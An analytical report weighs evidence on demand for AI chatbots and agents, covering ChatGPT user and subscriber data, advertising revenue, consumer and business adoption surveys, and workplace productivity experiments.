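OpenAI's records suggest that the first group was partly right. Chatterji and colleagues sorted users by sign-up date and counted the messages from each cohort. The earliest users sent somewhat fewer messages as 2023 went on, and their use did not start growing again until late 2024, long after schools had reopened. ChatGPT still grew because so many new people signed up. By the summer of 2025, the earliest users were sending more messages than ever.

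The novelty of ChatGPT was wearing off in mid-2023 for the people then using it, and this remained true for more than a year, but ChatGPT later grew far larger. One flat quarter is therefore weak evidence of a lasting plateau. The episode is less useful for judging the present, though, because at the end of 2023 ChatGPT had about a twelfth of its current audience and far more people had never tried it.

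### Saturation or lost share

ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025 but its rivals' did not, which suggests that a saturated market was not the cause. Sensor Tower, which estimates app and web use from a panel of some 5 million consumers, found that ChatGPT's monthly users rose by about 5% between August and November 2025, to 810 million, while those of Google's Gemini rose by about 30%, to 346 million, as The Information reported. ChatGPT therefore gained roughly 40 million users and Gemini 80 million. Their combined total grew by about 11% in three months, and Gemini accounted for two thirds of that growth despite starting with a quarter of the users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and postponed other projects to work on ChatGPT.

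The News in Data collected the most recent counts for the main assistants:

| Assistant | Company's own count | Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 900 million monthly (May 2026), 1 billion by about August | 662 million |
| Claude | none published | 245 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | |
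| Grok | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | |

By Google's count, Gemini grew by between 3% and 4% a month from May to August 2026, somewhat faster than ChatGPT did in the first half of the year. According to Sensor Tower figures in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), Claude's app had 640% more monthly users in mid-2026 than a year earlier and Meta AI's had 973% more, while ChatGPT's had only 62% more. But Claude started from a small base. ICTbusiness reports that its app had 56 million monthly users at that point, so it had gained about 48 million in a year, while ChatGPT had gained about 380 million, or eight times as many.

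Lost share therefore explains ChatGPT's period of slow growth better than saturation does, but ChatGPT can lose share without losing users, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts once for each. ICTbusiness reports that Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT only 5% less a month later than they had on average over the previous eight months. Some users did leave when OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. About four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app as on the previous day, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app. ChatGPT's audience still grew by about 100 million over the following five months.

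Data on who is joining are also evidence against saturation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that weekly users have increased on every continent since July 2023, fastest in Africa and Asia and in countries with low levels of human development. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a rising share of messages almost everywhere, and that use per person is still increasing in North America and Europe. The published data rank countries by messages per person but don't give the numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much growth is left in rich countries, where most people who can afford a subscription live. The Next Web put a billion weekly users at one in eight people online worldwide, which makes 1.2 billion about 15%. ChatGPT can't reach everyone online because it doesn't operate in China, but its ceiling could hardly be as low as 15%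 unless most people who try a chatbot stop using it.

None of these counts is good enough for fine comparisons. Sensor Tower's figure of 810 million monthly users in November 2025 conflicts with the nearly 900 million weekly users that The Information reported around the same time, because anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week is also a user that month. Either Sensor Tower's panel misses some people or OpenAI counts many people twice. The growth rates also differ. Sensor Tower's figures show ChatGPT growing by 36% in the six months to May 2026, while OpenAI's weekly count rose by only 25% in the ten months to July. That could mean that many of the new users open ChatGPT less than once a week, or that Sensor Tower changed its method.

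Estimates of Claude's users vary the most. Sensor Tower gives one figure of 56 million monthly users and another of 245 million, presumably because the first covers only the app. Similarweb put the app alone at 157 million in August. Gemini and Meta AI are hard to measure for a different reason. They are built into products that people already use, such as Android phones and WhatsApp, and a company's monthly user count includes anyone who tapped the assistant's button once. These sources can support little more than a comparison of several assistants by a single tracker over the same months.

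### What people use ChatGPT for

Chatterji and colleagues had daily message counts for every consumer account from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to September 2025. To find out what the messages were about, they drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and had an AI model sort the messages into categories so that nobody had to read them. They left out business accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

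| Use | Share of messages, mid-2024 | Share of messages, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, ideas) | 29% | 29% |
| Writing (mostly editing, summarizing or translating the user's own text) | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics) | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Daily messages grew nearly sixfold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. Messages that seemed work-related more than tripled, while the rest grew eightfold and rose from 53% to 73% of the total. This shift happened mainly because existing users changed their habits, not because new users behaved differently.

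This is a mixed result for OpenAI's revenue. People were finding ever more uses for ChatGPT, but the category that grew most was looking things up, which Chatterji and colleagues call a very close substitute for web search, and web search is free. They also cite an estimate that Americans got at least $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. That figure reflects both how useful people find chatbots and how much money the companies have yet to collect. The fall in technical help, however, may be good for revenue. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that programmers had moved to tools that use the models through metered access, which their data do not cover.

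The mix of uses may be settling. OpenAI says images and other media were the fastest-growing use in 2026, after it released a new image model in April, and made up 7.8% of messages. That is barely more than their share a year earlier, if the two studies sorted messages the same way.

### Whether users stay

OpenAI has not published the share of each month's new users who are still active a year later, which would be the best test of whether use drops as the novelty fades. Chatterji and colleagues instead report messages per weekly active user for each sign-up group. Active users who joined earlier send more messages than those who joined later, and the number has risen over time in every group. The researchers attribute the rise to better models and to people gradually discovering what existing models can do.

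The average number of messages per active user can rise simply because light users leave, so a rising average doesn't show that people stay. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 50 send two messages a day while the other 50 send ten. The average is six. If all the light users leave, the average rises 67% to ten, even though nobody is using the product more and total messages have fallen from 600 a day to 500. The total number of messages sent by the earliest users is better evidence because it includes the effect of people leaving. That total reached a new high in 2025, so the remaining users' extra messages more than made up for those lost when others left, but the total doesn't show how many people left.

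The newest data have a similar gap. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and May 1, 2026, and found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than in their first four weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) repeats the result as evidence that use expands over time. OpenAI's description of its method doesn't make clear whether people who stopped using ChatGPT count as zero or are left out of the average. If they count as zero and half of all users had stopped, the other half must have tripled their messages, so either retention was high or the average covers only those who stayed. Since the data end on May 31, the six-month figure comes entirely from people who joined in the first six or seven weeks of the period.

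A summary of the 2025 study on the news site Slashdot was gloomier, reporting that long-term users' daily activity had levelled off in June 2025 and that almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups. If so, the plateau had lasted only about three months and came in the summer, like the 2023 dip. The later sample can't be used to test this, because everyone in it joined after the study came out.

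Even a real increase in messages helps OpenAI only indirectly. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who sends 50% more messages pays the same and costs more to serve. OpenAI gains if heavy users are more likely to subscribe, move to a more expensive plan or see advertisements.

### Paying subscribers

The share of ChatGPT users who pay has risen, unlike at the invented company in the first section, even though ChatGPT has been growing fastest in poorer countries. Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026) cites press reports that about 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, paid for ChatGPT in July 2025. OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying subscribers in all at the beginning of December.

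The last two numbers aren't directly comparable because December's total includes business plans and February's does not, as Faisal points out. Adding the more than 9 million paying business users that OpenAI reported separately in February brings that month's total to about 59 million. The total therefore grew by about 70% in nine months, rather than doubling, and the paying share of weekly users rose from 6.6% to 8.3%. ChatGPT gained 41 million payers and 300 million users over the period, or about 14 payers for every 100 additional users, twice the share it had in February. On these numbers, the newer users can't be much less willing to pay than the early ones, unless many older users recently started paying.

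OpenAI has not published how much of this growth came from consumers. It had 7 million business seats in late 2025, up 40% in two months, and 9 million by the end of February. If business seats kept growing at that winter's slower rate, there would now be about 16 million, and consumer subscribers would have grown 68% since February, to 84 million. If business seats went back to growing 40% every two months, there would now be 41 million, and consumer subscribers would have grown only 18%, to 59 million, which is slower than the audience grew.

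Differences in price further weaken the link between subscriber numbers and revenue, so a record number of subscribers can come with strong growth in subscription revenue or with very little. Besides Plus, which has long cost $20 a month in the United States, OpenAI sells a plan called Go for less than half of that. If February's 50 million consumer subscribers all paid $20 and 34 million more have since joined at $8, subscribers would be up by 68% but revenue from them by only 27%. If 10 million of the original subscribers had also moved to the cheaper plan, revenue would be up by 15%. By contrast, one person on the $500 plan brings in as much as 62 people at $8.

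Payment records should be better than head counts for this purpose, but in 2025 they produced another false, or at least premature, alarm. That October, Deutsche Bank analysts reported that card spending on ChatGPT in the largest European countries had stalled since May. Yet worldwide, subscribers rose by more than 40% between July 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. The bank may still have been right about Europe, for which no comparable later figures are available. Card data also tend to miss subscriptions that employers pay for and those that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store. In the latter case, the payment goes to the store. A fall in card spending can therefore mean that customers have cancelled or that they now pay another way.

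### Advertising

About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT every week without paying. OpenAI began showing ads to some of them in early 2026, and less than 200 days later annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By November it was $2 billion. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer said it had risen to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (November 30), as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

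The last increase, from $2 billion to $3 billion annualized, deserves little weight because advertisers spend far more around Cyber Monday than on an ordinary day. Daily revenue rose from about $5.5 million to $8.2 million, so an extra $2.7 million on one exceptional day is enough to add $1 billion to the annualized figure. The $2 billion figure is more informative because it predates the holiday, and it means that advertising revenue doubled in under three months.

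OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small. Two billion dollars a year comes to about $1.80 for each person who does not pay, and some of that money comes from subscribers to the Go plan, who also see advertisements. A Plus subscriber brings in $240 a year, about as much as 130 free users. Advertising is also only about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of some $50 billion. If revenue from everything else OpenAI sells fell by 5%, advertising revenue would have to more than double again to make up for it.

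Advertising could become more important later because it earns money from growth in casual use, which mostly doesn't lead to subscriptions. OpenAI would need about $9 a year from each free user to bring in $10 billion. It can still show more advertisements and expand to more countries, and it says tens of thousands of advertisers have signed up. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for a particular result, such as a sale, so they can see fairly quickly what their money buys.

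It is disputed whether advertisers get enough in return for what they spend on ChatGPT. OpenAI cites an online shop that sold three dollars' worth of goods for every dollar it spent on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days. But MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about the advertisements' poor performance only days before OpenAI announced that the business had reached $1 billion. Advertisers, like consumers, try new products out of curiosity, and because the business is less than a year old, most of its campaigns are advertisers' first. Sales in January and February, after holiday budgets have run out, will be a better indication of how many advertisers return.

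## Surveys: what consumers and firms report

OpenAI's records cover only its own customers. Surveys also reach people who use a rival's chatbot or none at all, so they give a better idea of how many potential users remain. But they depend on people remembering and describing their own habits, and small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers.

### How many people use chatbots

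Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49% said yes, up from 33% in August 2024. The earlier survey asked whether people had "ever used" one, which included people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the true increase was probably a little more than 16 points. Much of the use is light: 24% of adults use a chatbot every day, 10% several times a week and 15% less often.

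The half of adults who don't use chatbots show little sign of starting soon. Only 20% of them said they were at least somewhat likely to use one within a year, and 12% were unsure. If all the likely ones started and no current users stopped, 59% of adults would be using chatbots by early 2027, or 65% if everyone who was unsure started too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, ahead of worries about privacy (54%) and accuracy (45%). Better models might ease worries about accuracy, but would probably do less about privacy concerns or lack of interest.

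Saturation may already be visible among the young. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* gives the share of each age group that uses ChatGPT:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |

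Among people under 30, the share rose by 15 points between 2024 and 2025 but by only 3 the next year. Among people aged 30 to 49, it rose by 14 points each year, and growth sped up in the two oldest groups. The question's wording also changed in the second year, which may explain part of the slowdown among people under 30. The change probably affected them most, because more of them had tried ChatGPT and could have stopped using it.

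A second American survey shows no slowdown overall. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a quarterly survey of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64. The researchers define generative AI, give examples such as ChatGPT, and ask whether people use it for their job and whether they use it outside their job. The share answering yes to either question was 45% in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the research, which has the same title. It was 54.6% in August 2025, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), and 62% in May 2026. The share rose by 0.8 percentage points a month in both periods. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job.

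However, the average time these workers spend using AI each week has been flat since November 2024. This could mean that people find a few uses and stop there. It could also mean that early users do more with AI each year while newcomers, who start out using it less, pull the average down. That would fit the rising message counts in OpenAI's records. Hours are also becoming a worse measure of demand. A programmer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all afternoon. The programmer would report ten minutes of use, but the company running the model would sell an afternoon's worth of tokens.

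One flat quarter means little in a survey, just as it does in user counts. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes personal use of AI as steady between August and November 2025, based on a poll of about 1,100 adults. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, use at work grew faster that quarter than in any earlier one.

### What users would need to be paid to stop

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2025 that Americans got $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024. They had people choose between keeping access to generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money, and varied the sum to work out how much people would need to be paid. The average user wanted $98 a month. Over 12 months and about 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion.

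This is nearly five times the price of ChatGPT Plus, which most users don't buy. Both can be true because the experiment took away all generative AI at once, whereas OpenAI can only take away ChatGPT. For example, a user who values ChatGPT at $98 a month and a free rival at $90 would pay at most $8 a month for ChatGPT before switching.

People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Their choices may be partly guesswork, and a few very high values can raise the average even when most are low. Search engines show why such figures should not be read as future revenue. In a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers, the median user wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, yet almost nobody pays for search, so search companies rely on advertising. The $98 figure for chatbots is good evidence that people would not readily stop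 using them, but poor evidence that they would accept a higher price.

### American firms since 2023

The best-known survey of firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, about 20,000 of which answered in late 2025. Its original question was whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025.

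In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of these data that seemed to show large firms giving up on AI. The rate among firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from around 14% in July to 12% in August. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, revisited the chart a year later. The fall was small, and only about 440 of the survey's 20,000 responses came from firms of that size, based on figures in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. With so few responses, even the chart's six-survey average can drift by about a point by chance.

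The Census Bureau changed the question in November 2025, so nobody can say how the earlier trend would have continued. The new version asked whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", which brought in marketing, accounting and other office work. Measured use jumped from about 10% to 17%, which the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes to the wording. According to Ramp (2026), a business payment card company, a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant starting a new trend.

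In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again. Following an executive order, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. The national figures since November 2025 come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's data:

| Period ending | Firms using AI | What the Bureau asked about |
|---|---|---|
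| September 2023 | 3.7% | AI in producing goods or services |
| Late 2025 | about 10% | AI in producing goods or services |
| November 16, 2025 | 17.3% | AI in any business function |
| April 19, 2026 | 19.8% | AI in any business function |
| October 4, 2026 | 24.6% | AI in any business function |
| October 18, 2026 | 24.2% | "Super Intelligence" in any business function |
| November 1, 2026 | 25.0% | "Super Intelligence" in any business function |

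Under the second wording, growth in use sped up, from 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks to 4.8 points in the next 24. Use also rose among large firms, which had supposedly turned away from AI, from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October on Willison's six-survey average. Some sectors showed signs of levelling off, though. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports no significant change between December and May in information (39.7%) or finance and insurance (33.9%), both well ahead of the average.

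The slight dip in mid-October could be noise or could be caused by the new name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms were unsure after the change, compared with 10% to 11% in late 2025, but finds no proof that the new name caused the increase. Some of the additional unsure firms may be AI users that would have said yes to the old question.

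Firms have forecast their own AI use fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found that firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected use to reach 22% within six months. In July it was between 21% and 22%.

### The claim that 95% of organizations got no return

*The GenAI Divide* stated that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, the most pessimistic figure on business demand. Challapally, Pease and colleagues published the report in July 2025 for NANDA, a project on AI agents at the MIT Media Lab. They reviewed some 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

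The 95% includes all organizations except the 5% that had successfully put a custom or task-specific AI tool into production. The researchers counted a tool as successful if users or executives had reported that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They didn't compare what organizations had spent with what they had gained, so the 95% doesn't measure return on investment.

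Only 60% of the organizations had evaluated such a tool, and 20% had run a pilot, so the 95% includes the 40% that had never evaluated one. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded (5% out of 20%), which is fairly normal for new software. The researchers also excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of the organizations had deployed, on the grounds that they help individual workers more than they help company profits.

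The sample is also too small to support the claim. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organizations. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 16%, and people whom researchers meet at conferences are not a random sample. The report went on to recommend AI systems that learn and act more independently, a field in which NANDA works. Its most useful finding about demand is that workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, although only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. This suggests more demand than the 5% figure does.

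*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In it, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Even if every firm that reported an effect used AI, about six in seven of the firms using AI reported none.

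Such firms may still have good reason to keep paying. For an employee who costs $80,000 a year, a $240 subscription pays for itself if it makes the employee 0.3% more productive, a gain too small for executives to notice in the firm's results. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. For that employee, this would be worth about $1,100 a year, which would cover a much more expensive subscription but only a small fraction of a salary. If the executives are right, the average firm has no reason to spend on AI at the rate of a heavy user. Yotzov and colleagues also found that employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms while executives expected it to cut jobs, so at least one group's forecast is wrong.

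### Whether firms go on from chatbots to agents

There is little direct evidence on agents, and most of it is old. Technopolis Group, which helped survey 3,500 British businesses for the UK government in early 2025, reports that 16% used AI and that 85% of those used tools that process or write text. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that only 7% of those AI users had agents, which is about one British business in ninety. Agents were far less capable then than they are now.

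More recent surveys measure how widely a firm uses AI, which is only loosely related to whether it uses agents. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The main tasks were writing, analyzing documents and looking things up, and two thirds of firms using AI used it only to assist workers. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI rose from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. Over the same period, the average number of kinds of AI technology used by those firms rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and just 10% of them described their use as extensive.

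These results are consistent with most firms installing a chatbot and stopping, but they could also hide growing use among early adopters, because the averages include many new users. If the British newcomers use 1.4 technologies each, as the early adopters did at the start, then the early adopters must now use about 2.0, a rise of over 40%, for the overall average to be 1.6. The ONS also counts large language models as one technology, so a firm's count would not rise if it replaced its chatbot with a hundred agents.

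Experience seems to lead individual workers to use AI more widely. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for longer used it for more of their tasks. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because four out of five occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but no single task has a rate above 70%, and people who do the same work often differ in whether they use AI for it. The researchers expect use to deepen as people gain experience. But workers who don't use AI for a task may have judged correctly that it would not help them much, and a survey of current use can't rule that out.

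### Why the surveys disagree

Survey estimates of AI use in American workplaces at the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%. The low figure comes from the Census Bureau and the high one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives; Allen discusses both. Three other surveys fall in between: one by Bick and colleagues, a Federal Reserve household survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), and a Gallup poll described in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

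| Who was counted, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees (Census Bureau) | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI on the job (Federal Reserve) | 25% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | 41% |
| Employees who used AI at work at all during the year (Gallup) | 46% |
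| Firms that use AI according to executives, weighted by number of employees (Atlanta Fed) | 78% |

Weighting matters because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If 90% of these large firms and 20% of all others used AI, the adoption rate would be 21% when counted by firm and 59% when weighted by employees. Allen considers such differences the most important cause of the gap between the surveys. But when the Census researchers weighted their own data by employment, the result rose only from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to 78%.

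Most of the remaining gap must come from who answers and how they interpret the question. An executive may know about projects that the person filling in the Census form does not, or may feel pressure to say that the firm is keeping up. Listing examples also helps respondents remember uses of AI. European statisticians ask about eight specific AI technologies, and the St. Louis Fed used the pattern of European answers to calculate that 34% of American firms would have reported using AI in early 2025 if asked the European question. Half as many reported using it when the Census Bureau asked its broader question later that year.

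Workers can use AI when their firm doesn't, or doesn't know that it does. In Britain, 55% of employees told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms reported using it. Estimates also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In Gallup's February 2026 poll of 23,717 employees, half had used AI at work during the year, but 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it every day. At the same subscription price, a forecast that counted the 50% as subscribers would predict nearly four times as much revenue as one that counted the 13%.

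### What a share of adopters leaves out

Adoption surveys count a bakery that asks a free chatbot for a slogan as one user, the same as a software company that spends a million dollars a month on tokens. The ONS found that free software was the most common way for British manufacturing, retail and hospitality firms to get AI. Allen warns that adoption rates don't measure the price or quantity of tokens, and thinks that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI.

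Surveys of AI use tracked AI companies' revenue only loosely in 2026. Between January and the end of June, the Census figure for the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22%, or by about a fifth. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and the filing of its first listing papers. In October, the Census figure was still near its record high, but OpenAI's revenue was flat.

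The surveys show a limit to how much growth can come from new customers. Since 25% of American firms use AI, that number can at most quadruple, and most of the firms that don't yet use it are very small. Among large firms, which have most of the money, the number of users can rise to at most two and a half times its current level. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic needs five to seven times its present revenue by 2030. To reach that, the company would need existing customers to spend much more, unless it can win large numbers of customers abroad or from its rivals.

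## Experiments: whether AI saves its buyers time or money

A firm may buy its first AI subscriptions because it hopes they will help, or because its competitors have them. To renew them, someone at the firm has to believe they helped, whether from measuring a benefit or feeling one. Few executives report that AI has affected their firm's results, but they can't observe what would have happened without it. Researchers can come closer by comparing workers who have AI with similar workers who don't.

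### Chatbots in customer support and office work

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant in stages. The assistant used a model of the GPT-3 generation, and the data predate ChatGPT. The researchers compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, although the company had not set the order at random. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the gain for novices at 34%. The assistant may have passed on the habits of the best agents, who had less to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt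 the work of top performers.

Support centers can turn saved time into money more easily than most workplaces, because an agent who finishes early can help the next waiting customer. If the number of issues stays the same, 88 agents who are 14% more productive can do the work of 100.

Saved time is harder to trace in an office. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a chatbot to email, documents and meetings. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, when Copilot ran on GPT-4-generation models. Half the workers got access for six months, and they spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the others. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. Time in meetings didn't change.

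A firm deciding whether to renew should look at the 1.3 hours, because the firm pays for every seat, including idle ones. Weekly use peaked at 55% of workers with access and settled at about 37%. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but they measured time from software logs rather than workers' impressions. The logs could not show whether workers produced anything of value in the time they saved on email.

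Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used Danish payroll records to study whether chatbots affected workers' pay or hours. The study was observational, with no random assignment of chatbots. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either pay or hours. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large productivity gains. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

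Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't cut their wage bills either, so any benefit to employers must have come from more or better work. The researchers couldn't test for that because their data on company revenue ended in 2022. Their result also doesn't rule out that a cheap subscription pays for itself, since an employee who costs $80,000 a year would need to become only about 0.3% more productive.

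### Programmers and agents

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has run two randomized trials with programmers (METR 2026). In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers mostly used models of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 generation. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. These developers knew their code very well, so AI was less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer.

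For the second trial, which began in August 2025, METR recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and collected more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals ranged from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

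METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others refused to join at all, partly because they didn't want to work without AI and partly because METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Still, the failed trial is better evidence about demand than about productivity, because people who turn down paid work to avoid losing AI for half of it are unlikely to cancel their subscriptions.

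The broadest evidence on agents published this year comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, who adopted AI tools released between 2022 and 2025. The study is quasi-experimental: the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

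| Output per developer | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Most of the gain never reaches users, because people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. The number of new apps in the large app stores has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The study covers only public code, and developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps just before a busy period. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects.

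Developers inside companies also produce more with agents. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or Microsoft's own Copilot CLI in January 2026 completed 24% more pull requests (batches of code submitted for colleagues to approve). The researchers, who work at Microsoft, compared the adopters with a forecast based on engineers who used neither tool. The gain didn't clearly fade in nearly four months, which is evidence that it wasn't just due to novelty.

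### One purchase decision

For a single worker, the purchase pays if

hours saved × hourly cost × share of saved time put to use > price

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, provide a price for agents. They studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its token bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer. For a chatbot seat, assume $30 a month. Assume also that an office worker costs $50 an hour and a developer $100:

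| Purchase | Hours saved a month | Share put to use | Value | Price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, time put to fair use | 5.6 | 50% | $140 | $30 | +$110 |
| Agent, small saving | 6.6 | 50% | $330 | $856 | −$526 |
| Chatbot, time mostly lost | 5.6 | 10% | $28 | $30 | −$2 |
| Agent, large saving | 43 | 50% | $2,150 | $856 | +$1,294 |

The chatbot rows use the 1.3 hours a week from the Copilot trial. The agent's small saving is TFD's 6%, applied to 110 hours of programming a month. Its large saving is 10 hours a week, the median that technical staff reported in a survey at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this survey along with the company's token records.

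If workers put half the saved time to use, the chatbot needs to save an office worker only 17 minutes a week to cover its price, while the agent must save a developer about four hours. A manager can buy the chatbot without much thought. The agent looks like either an excellent purchase or a terrible one, depending on whether the manager relies on developers' own estimates of the time saved or on measured times.

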